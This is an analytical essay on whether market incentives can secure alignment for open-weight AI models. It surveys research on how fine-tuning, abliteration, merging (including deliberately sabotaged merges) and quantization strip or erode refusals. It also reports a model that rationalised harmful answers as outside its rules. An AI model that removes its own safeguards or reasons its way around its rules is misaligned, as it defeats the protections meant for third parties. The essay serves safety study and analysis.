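# Open-weight AI models and the limits of market pressure for alignment

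## Open-weight models and the claim that markets will make aligned AI standard

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are public. Kimi K3, a language model from China, is an example. The American company Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so people use Claude by sending text to computers that Anthropic or its partners control.

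Open-weight models complicate market-based optimism, the view that ordinary commerce will make aligned AI standard. An aligned model uses its capabilities in keeping with human intentions, values and norms. On this view, customers will not buy AI that misbehaves, insurers will not cover it cheaply, and courts will make its makers pay for the damage. These pressures act on companies that sell something. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them, including people with no customers, no insurance and too little money to be worth suing.

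### What weights are, and what people can do with them

Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as an algorithm correcting the model by adjusting its weights when it makes mistakes. Nobody writes the model's knowledge or behavior by hand. Both are spread through the same weights, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model.

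Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer shows the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but has not been trained how to behave. If a user asks it for help with a crime, it may simply continue the text in the most likely way. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, and rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, often based on human ratings. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Researchers most often measure it by counting refusals, though alignment also includes qualities such as honesty.

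Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. So a person who could never have made a model may well be able to change it. Running and fine-tuning the very largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI.

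Anyone who changes a released model's weights is a modifier, whether a hobbyist or a bank. Modifiers commonly use three methods. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's own notes or a body of Icelandic prose. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without training from scratch. The simplest form averages the models' corresponding weights and works only for models of the same design. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires roughly several data-centre chips, and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which roughly fits a well-equipped desktop computer. A modifier may only want a cheaper or more useful model, but others want to remove the model's refusals. A copy whose refusals someone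 has intentionally removed is a safety-stripped model.

A company that hosts its model controls what paying users get and can monitor how they use it. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes how separate AI models screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, while a threat intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts. That team caught Chinese hackers using Claude to penetrate infrastructure networks in Vietnam.

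Downloaded weights come without that apparatus. Their holder can alter them and run them on a private machine, where the original developer (the organisation that trained and released the model) sees neither the questions nor the answers. The holder can also keep them indefinitely. A company can switch off a hosted model overnight, but it cannot delete downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but must rely on users to adopt it.

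People often call these models open source, but the term is loose because most developers withhold the training data and much of the training code. Only the weights matter for the argument about markets.

Open release lets researchers inspect models, firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages adapt models that were never tuned for them. After Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the American government to leave open weights unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but he wrote in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that his company had never advocated a ban.

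### How customers, insurers and courts could make AI safer

Market pressure, in this debate, means the incentives that customers, insurers and liability suits give a firm to make its AI safe.

Businesses have reason to pay more for an AI model that doesn't leak secrets, invent facts or ignore instructions, because they suffer when a model they put in front of their own clients does these things. Developers therefore have reason to compete to provide one. Optimists can cite Anthropic as an example. Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability," and The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quotes the company's president as saying, "It's actually really good for business to be safe." A Salesforce executive said that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic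 because they thought its model was more secure. Survey figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market in 2025, against 25% for OpenAI, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI disputes the numbers.

It is hard to tell how much safety contributed to those sales. Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. Much of what Anthropic's executives describe as customer trust is about whether the model does what customers ask. A model can do that and still help a customer do something that harms a third party.

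Insurers charge firms for risk. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim over its AI. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and the insurer has to charge more than that to stay in business. If the firm can show that it has halved the chance, its premium should fall by about $500,000, which its finance director can compare with the cost of the safety work. An insurer that can't estimate the chance may refuse to cover AI, and large clients may refuse to sign contracts with a firm that lacks cover.

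Firms plan for lawsuits before any harm occurs. A firm that expects to pay for the damage its product does has reason to spend on prevention as long as each extra dollar spent saves more than a dollar in expected damages. This works only if injured people can find the firm and the firm has something to lose. Anthropic had a lot to lose. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries, and Kahn thinks losing in court might have bankrupted it. The case concerned copyright, so it isn't direct evidence about safety, but it shows that a lawsuit can threaten the survival of a large AI developer.

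People call a safety measure an "alignment tax" if it costs its developer money or performance, and a windfall if it pays for itself. Training on human ratings was expensive, but it was a windfall because it turned raw models that would have embarrassed their developers into products. If the optimists are right, customers, insurers and courts can make more safety measures pay for themselves.

### Who expects this to be enough

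The people who come closest to market-based optimism attach conditions to it. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, argues that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AIs more than their builders' values will. He expects capabilities to improve step by step, whereas many in the field picture a single team building the first general AI and imposing its own intentions on it. At each step, he argues, companies will have to give customers what they want or lose to competitors that do, and the law will constrain them all. He grants that the enormous cost of training could concentrate the industry in a few firms, or that a government could take it over, and that either would weaken the competition his argument relies on.

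This supports optimism about alignment less than it first seems to, because Barnett assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem. His claim is about whose wishes an AI will serve, and he leaves open whether anyone can reliably make it serve them. He also treats regulation as a force alongside the market throughout.

Another writer has put rough numbers on this hope, under the heading of "alignment by default". The writer gives ordinary training techniques about a 15% chance of being sufficient, ordinary market incentives about 30% if the techniques alone are not, and conventional government policy about 20% if the market is not. The remaining 35% is for a world that needs something more unusual. Since the four figures add up to 100, they are probably shares of the whole, which puts the chance that ordinary techniques or market incentives will be enough at 45%. If the 30% is strictly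 a conditional probability, the chance is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30, or about 41%. Either figure is far from confidence. One critic thought even 30% was too high for the market, because researchers already have an excellent reason not to build something that kills them. The critic questioned why pressure from customers should add twice the 15% given to ordinary techniques.

In 2023 a third writer offered blunter advice to anyone who mainly wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas: they should solve alignment, because otherwise nobody will let them deploy it. The writer argued that society cares a great deal about safety once it recognises a danger, and that no board, government or public would accept a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The writer's model was the response to covid, which was late and often incompetent but still shut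 down whole countries. Mere doubt about a system's safety could be enough to stop its release. Even if there were only a 50% chance of such an obstacle, alignment would be worth a fortune to the company that had it. The writer did not think the work was on course, only that companies had a commercial interest in doing it.

One reader agreed that a firm must fix some safety problems to sell anything, but feared that firms would mistake those for all the problems and neglect more speculative dangers that customers don't notice. Training on human ratings can produce a model that only looks safe to the people who rate it. A more sympathetic reader replied that the argument relies on governments, the press and the public as well as customers, and that they would demand tests much harder to fool than a consumer's impression. Both readers assumed that the company that built the model decides when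 to deploy it.

The industry calls this idea the "race to the top", in which a firm that prospers by being safe forces its rivals to copy it. The more familiar fear is a race to the bottom, which Bengio and colleagues define as competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions for advantage. Time's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Dario Amodei, while working at OpenAI, grew concerned that market incentives could undermine safety. By October 2026 he was defending the race to the top. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports his examples, which were that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic could do both only because it had kept the weights to itself. Neither decision simply followed customer demand, as Daniela Amodei acknowledged at Stanford when she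 called it "uncomfortable" to tell a customer who wants the technology now that releasing it would be irresponsible.

### The open-weight objection

Someone who raises the open-weight objection can grant the optimists nearly everything they believe about companies like Anthropic. The argument runs as follows.

1. Market pressure leads an original developer to align its model.
2. Releasing the weights lets anyone alter the model.
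3. The alignment does not survive the alteration.
4. The pressure that moved the original developer does not reach the people who alter the model.
5. The altered copies are capable enough, and common enough, to cause the harm that optimists expected markets to rule out.

Therefore market pressure on original developers does not secure alignment.

Premise 1 is a concession to the optimists. If it is false, market-based optimism already fails for reasons unrelated to open weights, and the objection adds little. Premise 2 distinguishes open-weight models from hosted ones, whose developers can still see abuse and respond to it.

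Premise 3 concerns persistence, the degree to which an alignment property present at release survives modification. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the modifier means no harm. If alignment did persist, the lack of market pressure on modifiers would not matter, because even a modifier with no customers and no ethical concerns would still be distributing an aligned model.

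Premise 4 depends on who modifies the models. Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A critic of market-based optimism can use the same point, since customers, insurers and courts, like a ban, have the most influence over legitimate businesses. If market pressure did reach modifiers, those who damaged a model's alignment would be penalized and would have reason to restore it.

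Without premise 5, the misaligned copies would exist but do little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones in capability. Tse and colleagues observe that one person's modified copy can reach many users because people pass it on. The number of copies needed depends on the harm. A wave of fraud requires many people to have copies, while a biological attack might require only one copy. Amodei worries that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology.

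How much open-weight models weaken the case for market optimism also depends on which harm the optimists had in mind. Much of the worry about open weights concerns people using a compliant model to do damage, whereas much of the worry about alignment concerns AI systems escaping human control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies, because they lack substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. An optimist who hoped only that markets would prevent an AI takeover could accept a good deal of misuse without giving up that hope.

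So the objection needs all five premises. If each were 80% likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. In practice they are not independent, and the last three have to be true of the same copies. There must be a population of altered models that have lost their alignment, can still do serious damage, and have makers nobody can pressure. The objection would fail if hobbyists' models lost their alignment and escaped all pressure, but only companies' models were capable and widespread.

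## What it means for alignment to persist after release

Premise 3 of the open-weight objection is that a model's alignment does not survive alteration. But "alignment" covers several properties, and a change that destroys one can leave another almost intact.

### The properties that alignment covers

Refusal is the easiest property to measure, because a tester can send a few hundred harmful requests and count how many the model declines. An honest model doesn't tell the user anything it has reason to think false, though it can still be mistaken. A model follows its user's intent if it does what the user meant, even when the instruction was badly worded. A model whose values resist misuse refuses openly harmful requests and would also refuse to help with a harmless-looking step in a plan to hurt someone. An aligned model also has no goals of its own that it pursues against people's wishes,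 for example by gaining power or sabotaging attempts to correct it.

Some of these properties conflict. If a fraudster asks for a letter that will frighten pensioners into paying a fake bill, a model cannot both follow the user's intent and act on values that resist misuse.

A good score on one property is also weak evidence about the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests, including tests of factuality, flattery and scheming. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. That is more than chance would produce, and Jagadeesh and colleagues take it as a sign of some shared underlying tendency, but it is far too low to infer a model's honesty from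 its refusals. The figure comes from comparing different finished models, not copies of one model before and after modification, but experiments on modified models also show one property changing without another.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment on an open-weight OpenAI model trained to follow a written constitution, whose rules included honesty and avoiding harm. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. By the end, it answered them nearly as often as a copy that had never been trained on the constitution. On a separate test, its rate of lying barely rose compared with that copy's. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules did not cover the case, for instance that a shiv was "just a small weapon". A tester who only asked the model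 about its rules could easily have missed the damage.

### What is in the weights and what surrounds them

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, sorts safeguards into four classes. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, put controls such as content filters around it, and restrict who may use it. Missing knowledge and trained refusals are features of the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them, but it does not come with the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans.

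A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone who has the model can easily disable it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Of the safeguards that the reporters Baptista and Chen describe for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, only its training to reject malicious tasks is in the weights. They report that its developer also screened risky requests and monitored the model's work.

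A hosted model's safety record can make its weights look safer than they are, because the record also reflects any filters the developer runs. Suppose trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of the rest. On the developer's service, 2% get through. If someone downloads the model and runs it without the filter, 10% get through, even though the weights are the same. This increase isn't a failure of alignment to persist, because the filter was never part of the released model. To measure persistence, testers have to take the baseline score from the weights alone.

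### Persistence, trick prompts and tampering

Alignment persists after release if it survives changes to the model's weights. This is different from resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and can work on hosted models too. If a model falls for a certain trick on the day of its release, and falls for it just as often after a hospital has fine-tuned it, its alignment has persisted fully even though it resists jailbreaks poorly.

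Tamper resistance is the degree to which a property survives deliberate attempts to remove it from the weights. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removal burdensome. On that view, tamper resistance depends on how much data, computing power and skill an attacker needs. Ordinary modifiers don't want to remove the property, so the relevant questions for them are how often they weaken it by accident and how much of it is lost.

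Researchers do not define persistence consistently. Jagadeesh and colleagues define "alignment persistence" as robustness to adversarial pressure, and test it with hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for open-weight models, counts harmless fine-tuning as a tampering threat alongside deliberate attacks. A claim that a method makes alignment "persist" may therefore refer to hostile prompts, harmless fine-tuning or deliberate tampering, and success against one does not imply success against another.

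### Measuring how much survives

A simple measure of persistence is the share of safety training's effect that remains after modification:

retention = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

The floor is the score the model would have without safety training. It matters because even a model without safety training fails to help with some harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at release and its floor is 15%. If it refuses 75% after modification, retention is (75 − 15) / (95 − 15), or 0.75. If it refuses 17%, retention is 2/80, or 0.025. The model then still refuses about one harmful request in six, but nearly everything that safety training added is gone.

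Even with a retention of 0.75, the model in the example gives five times as many harmful answers as before, because it now answers 25% of harmful requests instead of 5%. Retention can also be negative, because a modifier can train a model to comply with more harmful requests than a model that never had safety training.

The result depends on the choice of floor. The floor could be the base model or a "helpful-only" model, which a developer has trained to assist users but not to refuse them. If the floor in the example were 40%, the copy that refuses 75% would have a retention of 35/55, or 0.64.

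The measure hardly works for some properties. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 44 prompts to test a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for malice and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, so the floor is 93%. Safety training could add at most seven points, so a drop from 100% to 96.5% would halve retention. Raw scores are more informative when a model would mostly behave well without safety training.

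### The safety gap

Retention doesn't measure what a model could do once it stopped refusing. A tiny model with no knowledge of biology can stop refusing entirely and still be useless to a bioterrorist. Dombrowski and colleagues address this by measuring the safety gap, the increase in a model's effective dangerous capability when someone removes its safeguards. They estimate that capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

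Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.7 and removal raises its compliance from 0.05 to 0.95. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.035 to 0.665, a gap of 0.63.

If removing a model's refusals doesn't change its accuracy, as Dombrowski and colleagues found was roughly the case, the gap equals accuracy times the rise in compliance. If compliance rises by 0.9, a model with an accuracy of 0.5 has a gap of 0.45, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 has a gap of 0.81. The refusals are equally fragile in both models and retention is identical, so the second model's gap is wider only because that model is more accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues saw this pattern in the two model families they measured.

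Better safety training can widen the gap too. If the developer in the first example reduced compliance from 0.05 to 0.01 before release, and removal still raised it to 0.95, the gap would grow from 0.63 to about 0.66. A model with no safety training has no gap. So the gap measures how far tests of the released model understate what a copy with its safety training removed can do. The danger depends more on the level of compliance after removal, which a developer can lower by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model.

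The product is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Their accuracy questions are multiple-choice and mostly harmless, and a model might do worse on the dangerous questions a real attacker would ask. Guessing also inflates the product, because a model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 on questions with four options. A rise of 0.9 in compliance would then give it a gap of 0.225.

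### Three modified models

One possible case is a copy that someone has stripped of refusals but that remains honest and obedient to its user. Halloran (2026) produced something close to this in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removing refusals from six open-weight models both by editing the weights directly and by fine-tuning. Editing cut the refusals of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 9.9%, while its score for following instructions went from 79.9 to 80.3. Fine-tuning cut refusals to 24.9% but also lowered the instruction score to 30.9. Across the six models, fine-tuning raised the rate of factually inconsistent summaries by an average of 41 percentage points, while editing slightly lowered it. Factual consistency isn't the same as honesty, but the edited copies had plainly lost one part of their alignment and kept most of another. They were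 also better than the fine-tuned copies at helping with cyberattacks, so for this kind of modification, a copy that stays obedient is more dangerous.

Editing a model to remove its refusals, known as abliteration, may also change its other behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their edited copies make 21,600 predictions about whether Warsaw shares would rise or fall, a task that the original models never refused. The edited copies predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one pair and 7 in the other, and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Neither the originals nor the copies had any skill at the task. Someone who relied on an edited model for advice would get somewhat different advice than the original would give, and a test of refusals would not reveal the difference.

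A specialist model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were trained further on educational chemistry texts. Their scores on tests of values fell, but the models with the strongest values beforehand stayed ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell much more, with the success rate of attacks rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry ones, the rate stayed at about 2%. So a modifier who knew about the problem and cared could have avoided most of it.

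A model that refuses less often may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer act on the difference. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) by fine-tuning 138 copies of eight models on harmless data. They fitted a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the copies. In 84 copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. In these, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the originals when applied at the end of the request, but just before the answer began, the separation had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size. The probe can't show whether the model uses the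 information it detects. Still, the results suggest that accidental fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, and that a repair would not have to teach the distinction from scratch.

Merging an aligned model with a stripped one raises a different difficulty because the result has two parents. Suppose the aligned parent refuses 95% of harmful requests, the stripped parent 5% and the merge 45%, with a floor of 15%. Retention relative to the aligned parent is 30/80, or 0.375, but the merge's refusal rate is 40 points higher than the stripped parent's. The aligned release is the right comparison because the open-weight objection is about whether the original developer's work survives.

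*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) offers some reassurance about a milder case, in which researchers merged instruction-tuned models with their own base models. As the base model's share of the merge grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper calls the base model a "Safety Floor" and argues that a merge cannot be less safe than a base model that is already public. The argument does not apply to a merge with a stripped model, because the stripped model may already be less safe than the base model. It is doubtful even in the milder case, since a merge that follows instructions well could be more useful to a criminal than a base model that only continues text.

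### Whether removing refusals is misalignment

Some people who modify open models deny that they are removing alignment in any sense that matters. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, concedes that a public chatbot should decline to explain bomb-making, but sees the refusals in most open models as one company's alignment, inherited from ChatGPT and reflecting American popular culture. Hartford argues that other groups deserve models of their own and proposes "composable alignment", in which each community starts from a model that refuses nothing and adds the values it wants. This rests on the view that a program on one's own computer should obey its owner, as a car goes where its driver steers. Another modifier, in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

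The charge of censorship is strongest when models refuse lawful requests, such as help with a violent novel. It is weak when a refusal protects third parties, because the people a bomb would injure have no say in how its maker configures a computer. Composable alignment also depends on someone choosing to add values back, and the next user is not required to. A researcher at a counterterrorism centre told NPR that some models stripped of their alignment answered and cheerfully encouraged a user who proposed to build a bomb.

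Much of the disagreement is about whose wishes alignment should serve. Writers on the subject distinguish value alignment, in which an AI acts on values good for people generally, from intent alignment, in which it does what a particular person wants. One commenter in an online debate argued that anyone can easily turn an open value-aligned model into an intent-aligned one, with little loss of capability. Any hope of peace through value-aligned models would then depend on the ethics of whoever holds the weights. Another participant replied that the values of present models are too shallow to count as value alignment. If that is right, removing those values takes away less than the first commenter supposed, though the modified model will still help a fraudster.

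Wang and colleagues' results partly support the modifiers. Their helpful-only GPT-4o failed in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not broadly malicious. A model can evidently lack refusals without a general tendency to harm or control people. However, the way a modifier removes refusals may matter. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple training against refusals produced emergent misalignment, where bad behavior learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations.

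Refusal training may also offer some protection against later modifications. Wang and colleagues trained models to give bad advice in narrow fields, to see how far the misbehavior would spread. Helpful-only and safety-trained versions became about equally misaligned when they were trained on examples of bad advice, but the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned when they were trained by rewarding bad answers.

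## What ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression do to alignment

A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own notes may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, though the size of the effect varies enormously with the data and the training. Merging and quantization usually seem to do less damage. Honesty and other parts of alignment seem to survive ordinary fine-tuning better than refusal does.

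### Why new training undoes old training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that the answers in the new data become more probable. Formally, it looks for weights w that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(w) = − Σ log p_w(answer | request)

The sum runs over the new examples, and p_w is the probability that a model with weights w gives to each answer. If no example contains a harmful request, the loss L does not depend on how the model treats harmful requests. A change that makes the hospital's notes slightly more probable therefore lowers L even if it also halves the refusal rate, and the hospital would see only that the loss had fallen.

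This explains why nothing protects refusals, but not why they break so much more easily than the model's knowledge, most of which the new data doesn't exercise either. One possible reason is that safety training changed little in the first place. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model and found that they differed mainly in the first few words of their answers. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but when the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that an opening apology is usually followed by a refusal, so safety training could get most of its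 effect by changing the opening words. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer starts by helping directly counteracts that change.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trace the weakness to the last layers of the network, where the model's internal recognition of a harmful request turns into a refusal. Aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Refusals broke to a similar degree whether the training examples were those whose effect on the weights conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random set. Modifiers therefore could not have avoided the problem by screening out the conflicting examples.

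*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers another explanation, which it calls elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so later changes to the weights tend to return the model to its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises this explanation as implying that larger models should revert more strongly.

### How much refusal a harmless dataset can cost

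Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first well-known measurements in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through one of these collections, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training Llama-2 to answer questions about pictures raised the share from 0% to 18.8%. If the base model's 68.6% is taken as the rate without safety training, Llama-2 kept roughly 77% of the effect of its safety training after the everyday instructions, even though its share of worst-graded replies grew more than fiftyfold.

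Newer models lose refusals too, and the kind of data matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues applied one recipe, with 1,600 harmless examples each time, to seven chat models. Broad instruction data, such as everyday questions or coding requests with helpful answers, raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in 54 of 63 copies. School maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42, all of them copies of a single model, OLMo-2-13B. These are some of their rates of compliance with harmful requests:

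| Model | New data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad instructions | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths or medical questions | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | Broad instructions | 24.3% | 46–92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Broad instructions | 3.1% | 23–34% |
| Qwen3-32B | Broad instructions | 2.1% | 13–22% |

The larger Qwen model lost less than the smaller one, the opposite of what elasticity predicts, but two models are weak evidence. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed compliance, typically by about 5 points and in one case by 26. The results in the table come from training a small add-on to the weights. When Cao and colleagues instead retrained all the weights of two of the models on broad instructions, compliance ended between 41% and 84%.

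Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task, as a bank might, can still make it less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on maths problems substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, although maths training did not harm the same model's safety in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The training settings may explain the difference. *DataRx* (2026) found that the damage from narrow tasks depends on how far each training step moves the weights, and suggests that earlier studies underestimated the damage because they trained cautiously and started from models with stronger safety training.

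*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported safety loss from fine-tuning comes from poor training choices. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on one of the instruction collections from the 2023 experiments, at first gave harmful replies to 16% of requests. Gentler training reduced this to about 5% and left the model just as useful. With a different instruction collection, the rate was 0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. The models were small, and the test was crude because it counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. Even so, the results show that a model can be fine-tuned on instructions without losing its refusals.

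Some of the measured loss may not be a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets for five passes, as someone seeking the best performance would. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common, whereas the 2023 figures came from a single pass. Both models with 8 billion weights ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model ended worse on average. The researchers also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter. The AI model grading the answers marked many of these as unsafe, although replying "B" to a request for a bomb recipe is a malfunction that gives the user no dangerous information.

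These results give a modifier little basis for predicting how a change will affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. They think that most well-meaning developers don't know they are deploying a less safe model. A modifier can reasonably expect that broad instruction data will weaken refusals noticeably unless they train gently or add safety examples, and that narrow data often won't. They can't tell which has happened without testing the finished copy.

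### Merging

A merge has no training data, so its effect on safety depends on arithmetic. Take simple averaging, and suppose safety training moved a particular weight from 1.0 to 1.4. If the other parent never had safety training and its weight is still 1.0, the average is 1.2 and half the change is gone. If both parents descend from the safety-trained model, and their own fine-tuning moved the weight to 1.5 and 1.3, the average is 1.4 and the change survives intact. A second method starts from the parents' common ancestor and adds the changes that each parent made to it:

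merged = ancestor + (parent A − ancestor) + (parent B − ancestor)

This keeps each parent's changes at full strength, but those changes can interfere with one another. Behavior doesn't map neatly onto single weights, but the arithmetic suggests that the parents' history matters most.

Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that one misaligned parent can make a merged model misaligned. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialist models with aligned ancestors in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models still complied with almost no harmful requests. The requests were direct and used no tricks, so this shows only that basic refusals survived. Merging a chat model with its own base model weakens the effect of its safety training, and in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* scores on toxic language settled at about 43% to 60%.

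Merging models that are safe on their own can produce an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes sabotaged models that refuse harmful requests before merging but produce a merged model that complies with up to 85.4% of them. The person merging them may mean no harm, and testing the models separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

Other methods use merging to protect safety. Kim and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, starting from the original model, so that the result stayed close to it. This amounts to repeatedly merging the new model with the aligned original, and it cut harmful replies to about 3% without any safety examples. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model to preserve its alignment. The survey lists safe merging of medical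 models as an open problem, because such models also have to stay accurate and express doubt when they should.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. With 4 bits there are 16 values, and if they are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.07. With 2 bits there are only four, and the error can reach 0.33. Unlike fine-tuning, rounding doesn't push the model towards helpful answers or any other target, so there is less reason to expect it to damage refusals in particular.

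The evidence on quantization is mixed, as one might expect from an error with no consistent direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews tests of quantized chat models and notes that safety rose in some and fell in others, depending on the model and the method. Individual answers can flip even when average accuracy stays flat. *Silent Alarm* (2026) says that quantization generally degrades safety, but cites work in which 4-bit versions kept or even improved a model's trustworthiness. More severe compression is riskier for small models. The first paper describes an experiment in which researchers wrote a compliant opening into the model's answer, and the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. A hobbyist who runs a large model at 4 bits probably gets refusals close to the original's, but a tiny model at 2 bits is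 worth testing separately.

### Emergent misalignment

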